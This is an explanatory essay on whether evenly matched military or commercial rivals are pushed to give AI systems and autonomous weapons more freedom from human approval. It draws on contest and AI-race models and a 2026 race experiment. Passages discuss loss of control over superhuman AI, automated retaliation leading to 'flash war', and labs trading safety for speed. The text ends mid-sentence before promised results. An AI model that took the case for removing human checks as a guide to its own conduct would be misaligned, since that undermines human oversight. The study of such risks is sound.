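# Competitive pressure to expand AI autonomy when opponents are evenly matched

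## What parity, autonomy and human control mean

Armies, trading firms and computer-security teams run machines that can act faster than the people responsible for them. Those people decide how much a machine may do without human approval. A rival can push them to allow more, because a side that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Many people suspect that this pressure is strongest when the two sides are about equally strong, because a small advantage could then decide the contest. Testing this idea requires careful definitions, since people use "parity", "autonomy" and "human control" to mean several different things.

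Suppose two armies hold opposite banks of a river. Each has a thousand attack drones of the same make and equally skilled crews. On both sides, a drone that finds a vehicle sends back a picture and waits for its pilot to approve the strike. Each army destroys about as many vehicles as it loses. The wait lasts fifteen seconds, which is long enough for some vehicles to reach cover. One commander works out that drones allowed to strike at once would catch those vehicles but would sometimes hit an ambulance. She has to decide whether to change the setting, knowing that the officer on the other bank can make the same calculation.

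The technology for this exists. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of one such weapon. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), by Martyshchenko, describes similar Ukrainian software that picks out a target from a kilometer away, when the person using it may not see the target. Neither report is evidence that an even balance of forces drove either army to use this technology.

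### Parity

Parity is a state in which each rival would have about an even chance of winning if neither changed anything. It concerns odds, and equal odds can come from unequal means. Economists who study contests write this down compactly. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), which deals with darts players, uses the standard two-player form, in which contestant 1 wins with probability

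p₁ = θ₁e₁ / (θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂).

Here e is the effort a contestant puts in and θ is how much each unit of effort counts. The odds are even whenever θ × e is the same for both contestants. In this model, an army with 1,000 ordinary drones is at parity with an army that has 500 drones, each twice as effective.

Similar technology is therefore a poor measure of parity. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, explains military enthusiasm for AI by pointing to competition with "near-peers who can access similar capabilities". Two such powers might still face very uneven odds in a particular fight, because one has shorter supply lines or better-trained crews. Scholars of war have run into the same problem. Power transition theory holds that war becomes more likely as a dissatisfied state catches up with the dominant one. Scholars who use the theory usually measure this by total economic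 output or by an index of national capability that includes steel production, population and military spending. A challenger counts as having caught up at 80 percent of the dominant state's power. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, argue that such totals are poor predictors of who wins. Japan won its 1904 war with Russia even though Russia's index score was more than double its own. Testing whether parity leads to delegation therefore requires evidence about the odds in the contest itself, which budgets and chip counts don't provide.

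A close development race is different from parity on the battlefield. Two laboratories may be weeks apart in building a new targeting system while their governments' forces are very unequal, and two armies may be deadlocked although one has far better software. Developers in a close race are tempted to cut testing to finish first, while commanders in an even fight are tempted to loosen the limits on machines they already have.

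Confusing parity with rivalry in general does the most damage. A warship's crew has good reason to let its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, whether a superpower or a militia launched them. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Military Times filed that story under the American operation against Iran, in which the two sides were not evenly matched. In such a case, the pressure for speed comes from having an enemy at all, or from wanting to win quickly and cheaply.

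*Power parity, commitment to change, and war* distinguishes a challenger's opportunity to win from its willingness to fight. It treats parity as the opportunity and an extraordinary arms buildup, larger than the dominant state's, as the sign of willingness, and finds that each raises the probability of war. The autonomy an army gives its drones might likewise depend on how even the odds are, how badly the army wants to win, or both. A study of only bitter, evenly matched enemies couldn't separate these explanations.

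### What people can hand over

Autonomy is the range of decisions a machine is allowed to make and carry out without a person's approval. Many machines could do more than their owners let them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can recognize and track targets and coordinate with other drones, and could plausibly run a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage. An army that buys smarter drones therefore doesn't widen their autonomy unless it also lets them make more decisions without approval.

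People can give a machine more autonomy, more speed or more resources, such as drones, computing power or money to trade with. More speed means less latency, the delay between an event and the machine's response to it. From here on, "delegation" means a decision by people to increase any of these three.

Speed, resources and autonomy often grow together, but each can grow alone. Ukraine's Hryfon Zakhid is a tablet app that lets one person pass targets to drone crews instantly, without a radio call (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*). It makes the whole chain faster while people still assign the targets. The commander by the river could add resources by ordering another thousand drones and training another thousand pilots, without changing the approval rule. Or she could let a drone choose its own target on a slow night patrol, which would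 give it more autonomy without making it fly or shoot faster.

Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Ukraine is short of people, so its engineers are building autonomy into drones and ground robots to let one operator run several at once. Each machine needs more autonomy because one person cannot fly five bombers by hand. A manpower shortage like this would push an army towards autonomy whether it was winning comfortably or losing, so a rise in autonomy during an even war does not by itself show that the evenness caused it.

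### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers describe human control by where a person is in relation to a "loop", the process that leads a machine to act. Many borrow their wording from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. The Patriot air-defense system, for example, can select a target by itself, but a person has to press a "Confirm" button before it engages, as The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* explains.

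With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how an operator normally controls it directly but switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Navy crews have used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement with a tiny fraction of American military power.

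A human is out of the loop when no person can approve or stop the machine's action in time. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and destroys them on its own. Just Security describes it as arguably a fully autonomous weapon, so the category is decades older than the present debate.

The line between a person on the loop and a person out of it is blurry because it depends on whether the person can intervene "in time". Human Rights Watch treated a weapon as effectively out of the loop if the supervision over it was too limited to matter. A crew member who has ten seconds to stop a gun supervises it, but half a second is too short for the stop button to be useful. A machine can therefore go from on the loop to out of the loop by getting faster, even if no rule changes. A person in the loop may also lack the time, information or authority to refuse, in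 which case the approval is only nominal.

Some specialists would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons, complains that loop language suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He thinks the judgment that counts is the one people exercise when they authorize and launch the weapon.

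Both have a point, but the labels are still usable if we specify which decision they refer to. For a weapon, the natural choice is the decision to attack a particular target. By that standard, a missile that searches for its own target after launch and cannot be recalled has no human in the loop, no matter how carefully someone decided to fire it. This classification does not settle whether using such a missile is acceptable.

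### The decision cycle

Military writers usually explain the value of speed with a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and Korean War fighter pilot. In his "OODA loop", a combatant observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. In the river case, a camera picks up a vehicle, somebody works out that it is an enemy truck and not an ambulance, the pilot approves the strike, and the drone dives. A side that completes this cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the previous one, so the opponent acts on outdated information. The idea is still current. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) associates military advantage with going through the steps "more skillfully and rapidly than an adversary".

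General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli). White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes where this shift ends. At extreme speeds, the deciding step becomes the bottleneck and is removed, and the system fires once its confidence in a prediction crosses a threshold that people set beforehand. White sees this already in missile defenses such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.

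Boyd did not think speed was enough. Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that Boyd put orientation at the center of the model and held that real advantage came from disrupting the enemy's understanding of events. An army that saves fifteen seconds by having software do the orienting may send its drones to attack decoys. Daniels similarly objects that the emphasis on speed neglects what AI cannot do.

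So even if speed wins, that is a reason to remove the person only if the person is the main source of delay and the machine can tell trucks from ambulances about as well as the pilot can. Either condition can fail. If the drones by the river needed three minutes to reach a vehicle after the pilot approved the strike, removing the approval step would save fifteen seconds, while doubling the drones' speed would save ninety.

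### Two claims that evidence can test

The suspicion about evenly matched rivals contains two claims, and they could come apart.

The parity claim is that delegation rises as rivals become more evenly matched. Contest models give it some formal support. In the simple model in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, both contestants put in less effort as they become more unequal, so effort peaks when they are even. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies contests fought on several fronts at once. In its model, an organizer who wants to maximize total effort, and may treat the players differently, gives the weaker one a headstart, though it may be zero.

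Effort in these models is a sacrifice that a contestant makes to improve the odds. Handing decisions to a machine resembles that in some ways, but anyone who relies on the resemblance has to argue for it. The darts paper also has a variant in which the weaker contestant tries harder as long as the stronger one's advantage stays below a certain size, so the weaker side's effort would peak somewhere short of parity.

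The best test would follow the same pair of rivals over time. Koch, a US Army captain, applied this approach to war, predicting that two states become likely to start one when they reach military parity and less likely when they leave it. A similar study of delegation would record what each side allowed its machines to do before, during and after a period of parity, with technology and hostility as constant as the historical cases allow. Researchers would need to measure the balance between the rivals before any change in permissions, because delegation can itself create or end parity.

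The claim would be doubtful if permissions widened just as much when one side was far ahead, if they widened fastest on the losing side, or if rivals drew level and changed nothing. Rising autonomy in a single evenly matched war is weak evidence without an uneven war to compare it with.

The rules claim is that rules requiring human control give way when delegation rises. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues more flatly that states will use autonomous technology if their survival depends on it, even if that means taking people out of the loop. But few contests threaten a state's survival, and in those that do, it remains to be shown that survival depends on autonomy.

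A rule requiring human approval can give way in several ways. A government may repeal it or add an exception, units in the field may ignore it, or approval may become a formality. Evidence against the claim would be a side under heavy pressure that had machines able to strike unaided, yet kept a real human decision in place and visibly missed targets as a result. The Altius shows restraint of this kind, but a company's account of how customers use its drone is weak evidence of what those customers would do in a war they might lose. Cases where no rule ever required a person's approval don't bear on the claim. This excludes the Phalanx, because no US rule forbids its automatic mode.

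## The case that evenly matched rivals are forced to delegate

The best-known version of this argument comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview, he told Luisa Rodriguez that war may be heading for a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond and they have to hand control entirely to machines. This could happen even if nobody wants it. Scharre says senior American officers strongly believe that people should stay in control, but they could still be forced to give up that control if they have to fight an army that has already done so.

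Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others. Scharre and others who make it rely little on the rivals being evenly matched. The idea that an even match adds to the pressure comes mostly from economists' models of contests and races.

### From fast machines to absent humans

The argument begins with speed. A person who controls a weapon remotely needs a communication link. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, points out that an enemy can disrupt or capture this link, that the link may reveal the weapon's location, and that there is always some delay between the operator's command and its execution. A weapon that decides for itself avoids these problems. Scharre starts from the automatic mode on a warship's missile defenses and expects this narrow domain of machine warfare to widen over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones on each side react to one another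 along a whole front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step into a particular exchange.

Shooting down a missile is an odd task to generalize from, though, because the target is an object, the crew has seconds to act, and firing is nearly always right. Sauer separates guns like the Phalanx from autonomous weapons for roughly this reason, noting that the guns repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings. Choosing which trucks to attack in a town full of civilians is a different kind of problem.

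Scharre himself concedes that human cognition is still valuable in war, and that armies have usually gained more from working out how to use a new technology than from having it first. Faster weapons also don't always make a war faster. Scharre notes that drones seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

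Even an army that doubts the value of speed has to consider what its rivals will do. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary who did much to bring AI into the American military, imagined competitors who "go to Terminators" and asked, if "their decisions are bad, but they're faster, how would we respond?" Work had made the same point in March 2016, in remarks that Sauer discusses. He said the United States would not give machines lethal authority except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

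Work left the question open, and one good answer is that bad decisions lose battles. A drone force that fires instantly but often misidentifies vehicles will hit its own side. Sauer notes that the prospect of friendly fire at machine speed gives armies a reason to keep people in the chain as a fail-safe. Matching a reckless rival makes sense only when the speed gained outweighs the accuracy lost, which will be true of only some tasks.

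Uncertainty about a rival's AI supports Work's case more. An army can count a rival's tanks, but Scharre doubts that it could tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Sauer observes that full autonomy may require only a change in a software setting. A government willing to limit autonomy as long as its rival does may have no way of knowing whether the rival is doing so.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also describe a feedback loop in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Sensors deliver more information than commanders can absorb, so commanders rely on AI to interpret it. They then decide faster, which leaves the enemy less time to respond, so the enemy relies on AI too. In the paper's illustrative story, a new weapon makes surprise attacks swifter and stealthier. Officials who have insisted for years on a human in the loop reluctantly give AI control of retaliation.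 They would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their adversaries to refrain. One side's system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the other side's system strikes back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the 2010 stock market flash crash.

This loop works only when one side's delegation shortens the other side's deadline for the same kind of decision. That is plausible for retaliation against missiles, but much less so for deciding which town to defend or whether to go to war. The story also begins with officials finding that AIs reliably make better decisions than people do. Without that finding, handing over retaliation would be a far harder choice, and Work's bad but fast machines would not meet that standard of decision-making.

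The remaining step in the argument is that leaders may accept great danger to avoid falling behind or losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine commanders who believe that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while abstaining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They argue that such leaders may rationally risk human extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

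Whether a country should build the weapons depends heavily on what defeat would mean. Put victory at 1, defeat at 0 and extinction at −L, and assume that a country which builds the weapons and keeps control of them has an even chance of winning. Abstaining is worth 0.01. Building is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × L, which is better only if L is below 4.4. The leaders would therefore have to think that the gap between defeat and extinction is less than 4.4 times the gap between victory and defeat. They might think so if defeat meant the annihilation of their people, but they should not if it meant losing a border province.

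According to a critique in Lawfare, falling behind in military AI may not mean defeat, because the competition has no finish line and knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up one's competitors.

None of these arguments requires the rivals to be evenly matched. Scharre's reasoning applies to any rival worth worrying about. Work's competitor differs from the United States in its willingness to delegate, and could be stronger or weaker. The commanders who face a 99 percent chance of losing if they abstain are far from evenly matched with their opponent. The pressure to delegate is greater between evenly matched rivals only if a given advantage changes the result more when the contest is close.

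### A game played at even odds and at long odds

In a game between the two commanders on opposite banks of the river, each values a win at 100 and a loss at 0. Each can supervise her drones, with a pilot approving every strike, or delegate and let them strike immediately. Delegating lowers a commander's payoff by 10 because of the risk of accidents, such as hitting ambulances or her own trucks. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one delegates, she wins 70 percent of the time.

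| | The other supervises | The other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **She supervises** | 50 for her, 50 for the other | 30 for her, 60 for the other |
| **She delegates** | 60 for her, 30 for the other | 40 for her, 40 for the other |

If the other commander supervises, a commander earns 60 by delegating and 50 by supervising. If the other delegates, she earns 40 by delegating and 30 by supervising. Delegating is better by 10 in both cases, so both commanders do it. They get 40 each instead of the 50 each they would have had if both had supervised, because delegation causes accidents and, when both do it, neither improves her odds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The commanders are "forced" in the fairly exact sense that neither can do better by refusing alone. This result assumes that they play once and can't make a binding agreement.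 Repeated play can change the outcome.

Now suppose one army starts with a 95 percent chance of winning and the other with 5 percent. The strong side has little left to gain. Suppose delegating while the other side does not adds 3 points to the strong side's chance and 7 to the weak side's. The strong commander would go from 95 to 98, then drop to 88 after the 10-point penalty for delegating. The weak one would go from 5 to 12, then drop to 2. Neither delegates. Neither would follow if the other went first, assuming that the original odds return when both delegate. The strong side would get 85 by following and 88 by holding out, and the weak side would get −5 by following and 2 by holding out.

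The parity claim holds in this game, but the loss from accidents matters as much as the balance of forces. If that loss were 2 instead of 10, both armies would delegate even at 95 to 5, while at 25 neither would delegate even at even odds. An army that becomes less worried about ambulances can therefore loosen its rules without any change in the balance.

Both armies also delegate over a wide range of starting odds. Suppose that delegating always multiplies a side's odds by 7/3, the factor that raises a 50 percent chance of winning to 70 percent. Delegating then adds about 3 points for a side that starts at 95 percent and about 6 for one that starts at 5. With accidents back at 10 points, both armies delegate as long as the weaker one starts with a chance of about 19 percent or more, and neither does if it starts below about 9 percent. An army with a 30 percent chance of winning is therefore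 in the same dilemma as one with 50. In this game, the pressure to delegate eases when the contest is very one-sided, and few wars between serious rivals look that way in advance.

### How hard level rivals try

The commanders could only say yes or no, but most decisions about autonomy are matters of degree, such as how many drones may strike unaided, or for how many hours a day. The contest formula used earlier to define even odds, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, can represent these choices. When a unit of effort counts equally on both sides, efforts of x and y give the first side an x/(x + y) chance of winning.

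Let the prize be worth V to both, and let a unit of effort cost c₁ to the first side and c₂ to the second. The first side chooses x to make V·x/(x + y) − c₁x as large as possible. It should keep adding effort until one more unit gains exactly what it costs, which happens when V·y/(x + y)² = c₁. The same reasoning for the second side gives V·x/(x + y)² = c₂. Adding the two conditions gives total effort:

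x + y = V/(c₁ + c₂).

Putting that back into the second condition gives the first side's own effort:

x = V·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

With V = 100 and c₁ = 1, the results for three kinds of rival are as follows.

| Rival's cost per unit (c₂) | Own chance of winning | Own effort | Rival's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a weaker rival) | 75% | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 1 (an equal rival) | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
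| 1/3 (a stronger rival) | 25% | 18.75 | 56.25 | 75 |

A competitor tries hardest when its rival is evenly matched, because effort is less necessary against a weaker rival and less worthwhile against a stronger one. But its effort falls by only a quarter when the rival is three times as efficient, or a third as efficient.

Total effort, by contrast, keeps rising as the rival improves, from 25 to 50 to 75, because a more efficient rival makes so much more effort. If "effort" stands for the number of drones allowed to strike on their own, a battlefield would have more of them when the rival was clearly superior than when the two sides were level. Each side's spending is highest at parity, at 25, compared with 18.75 in both unequal cases. Anyone testing the parity claim therefore has to decide whether to measure one army's effort, the two armies' combined effort, or their spending. The curve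 also leaves out delegation that saves effort, as when one pilot runs five bombers.

### Caution that depends on the lead

The most extreme formal version of the parity claim comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

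A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that e = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety just over Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking would earn the runner-up about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would earn it (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 0.5, the leader chooses 80 percent safety if its lead is 0.4 and 20 percent if its lead is 0.1. With no lead, the winner takes no precautions and disaster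 is certain.

That result is so stark because the team with the higher score always wins, so even the smallest edge decides the contest. Real contests also involve luck. In the river game, where being the only side to delegate raised a commander's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, evenly matched commanders gave up some safety but would have kept their pilots if accidents had been harmful enough.

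The teams also have to know that they are evenly matched. If none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that exceeds 1. The actual gap in capability then makes no difference. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows the capabilities and about 67 percent when everybody does. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, since people usually expect openness to make a race safer. If Scharre is right that armies can't easily compare their algorithms, rivals in a military race may be more like the teams that don't know the capabilities.

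Enmity also affects how much caution a lead allows. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less painful relative to winning. Halving enmity (e) in this way doubles the safety that a small lead allows, but has no effect when teams are exactly level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *International Races for Risky Technologies*, found that hostility can reverse the effect of a closing gap. In their model of competing states, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, as the parity claim would suggest. A highly hostile laggard close behind the leader uses the technology to try to get ahead despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe development to the trailing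 player.

Growth economists have a milder version of the parity claim for ordinary markets. In a 2001 model by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, firms innovate one step at a time, and a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead. Two level firms compete away much of each other's profit, so each has a strong reason to innovate and get ahead. If level firms earn 10 each, a leader earns 30 and a laggard earns nothing, one step forward is worth 20 to a level firm and 10 to a laggard. If customers become more willing to switch and level firms earn only 2, the step is worth 28 to a level firm and 2 to a laggard. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and laggards less.

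This idea is more careful than "rivalry makes everyone race" because it predicts that the same increase in rivalry will have opposite effects depending on the gap between rivals. Its weakness as a guide to delegation is that innovation in these markets carries no danger of accidents.

### Shared disaster and the models of 2026

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. The further the frontier moves, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm should keep advancing as long as the proportional gain in its profits from doing so exceeds the hazard rate of disaster.

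In one of their examples, the firms divide a market according to the difference between their technologies. A firm level with its rival gains β + γ/2, where β is what better technology is worth apart from rivalry and γ is how strongly market share responds to a lead. A firm t units ahead of a rival stuck at the starting point gains only β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, the level firm gains 0.8 and a firm two units ahead gains about 0.42.

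Fudenberg and Koh call the gain to a firm that is level with its rival the "neck-and-neck racing incentive", and it sets a ceiling on how far the technology goes. If the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by e^0.4 with each unit of technology, the ceiling is about 3.5. If market shares didn't depend on technology, the firms would stop at about 1.0.

However, this comparison is with a leader, and the same formula gives a trailing firm an even larger proportional gain, although in this model a firm trails only after it has stopped for good. The ceiling also holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the delay is long enough, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would trail for a long time before its rival noticed and stopped too.

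A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research raises the safety threshold at a steady speed g, lower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is past that threshold. In the restrained equilibrium they construct, a firm that is behind always races, and a firm that is ahead may wait for it. Level firms that are somewhat past the threshold pause together, then advance at the pace of safety research. Joint restraint becomes possible when the firms are level, which is the reverse of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

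Whether the firms restrain themselves depends on the disaster rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If the disaster rate is below this amount, racing is worthwhile even for the pair, and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not an equilibrium. A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the disaster rate is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down briefly even against such a rival, so a race at full speed can't be an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, joint racing and joint restraint can each be an equilibrium, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.

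With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the danger grows with the lead over safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant rate. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer restraint. Yet in one worked case, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting, so it races even though the gain is less than 2 percent.

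This escape works because the disaster ends both firms' profits, but a military accident may harm only one side. If a commander's drones hit an ambulance or her own trucks, her opponent loses nothing and may even benefit. Mutual restraint at parity is more plausible for dangers that both sides share, such as an accidental nuclear war or the loss of control over a very powerful AI. Secrecy is a further obstacle, since a change in a drone's software can stay hidden for a long time. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their newest technology for a while, restraint in the middle range of risk survives only if the delay is short enough, though at high enough risk it survives any delay.

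Other models from 2026 concern the number of rivals rather than how evenly matched they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning is close to that of Hendrycks's reluctant generals, but it doesn't require the rivals to be evenly matched.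 Rivalry can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' trials, and an army might similarly let its enemy find out first what goes wrong with a new weapon.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition between labs. In its model, three identical labs each choose how much computing power to put into advancing AI. Arriving early improves a lab's chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff.

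Gan measures the pressure as the cut in cumulative danger a lab would demand before accepting one more month of delay, which is 8.3 percent for racing labs. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, and each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others for another 0.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. These figures come from a scenario in which racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The contest explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule when the danger is lower.

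One lab's restraint helps only a little. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The common rule would lower it to 6 percent. Gan's labs therefore face much the same dilemma as the two commanders, but his model cannot show whether being evenly matched causes it, because he never makes the labs unequal.

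His formula for who wins the prize does contain a parity effect. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With two labs, an extra month would add about 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning if the odds were even, but less than 0.4 points if its chance were already 95 percent or only 5 percent. Anyone who adopts this formula has assumed a good part of the parity claim before doing any analysis.

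Tullock's formula behaves differently because it compares efforts by their ratio. If the rival's effort stays fixed, a side gains most from an additional unit of effort when it has made the least so far. Which formula suits a drone battle depends on whether the advantage comes from being two seconds faster or from being twice as fast.

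## The case that falling behind, not being level, drives delegation

A football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward for a corner, leaving its own goal empty. Level teams rarely do this, and a team that is ahead has no reason to. Some people expect armies to treat their machines the same way. They think a side gives its machines more freedom because it is losing, or fears it soon will be, and has little left to gain from caution, not because the two sides are evenly matched.

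A commander who is far behind may still delegate if she has more at stake than her opponent. In the river game, at odds of 95 to 5, the weaker commander kept her pilots because delegating would have raised her chance of winning by 7 percentage points, worth 7 to her, while accidents would have lowered her payoff by 10. But that assumed both commanders valued winning equally, at 100. The stronger army may be fighting for a province while the weaker one is fighting for its country's survival. If the weaker commander values winning at 300, the same 7 points are worth 21, and she delegates. The stronger commander's payoffs haven't changed, so she still doesn't delegate.

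The higher stake changed the weaker commander's mind, but a higher stake would affect level rivals even more. If two evenly matched commanders each valued winning at 300, either would gain 60 by being the only one to delegate. So this argument works only if, as a side's position gets worse, the stakes rise or accidents matter less. Both are plausible. A government that could survive a stalemate may not survive a rout, and an army about to be overrun will lose its trucks whether or not its own drones hit them. If the weaker commander lost 6 to accidents instead of 10, she would delegate even with a stake of 100.

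Another argument works even if the stakes are equal. Suppose the side that has destroyed more vehicles by dawn wins, and that the other side's total won't change overnight. A commander is 20 vehicles behind. Supervised drones would certainly gain her 10. Unsupervised drones have a one-in-four chance of gaining her 25, and otherwise set her back by 5. They gain only 2.5 on average, but they are her only chance of winning. If she were level, she would choose the supervised drones, since a certain gain of 10 would be enough to win.

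On this view, parity makes a commander more cautious. The argument depends on delegation having more variable results than supervision. That seems right for new targeting software, but less so for a ship's gun that the navy has tested for decades. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reviews research on tournaments that gives the argument some support. People often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win, although the effect varies with the rules and with how they have done so far.

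### The 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played companies racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

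Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum danger was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their appetite for risk did not predict how often they chose it. Players in a 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent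 of the time, so the danger did make some difference.

The findings about rivalry came from exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onward. Players tended to copy their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

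The effect of being ahead or behind is less clear because it depends on what the player did in the previous round. The coefficients in the fullest model imply the following changes for each additional step of lead.

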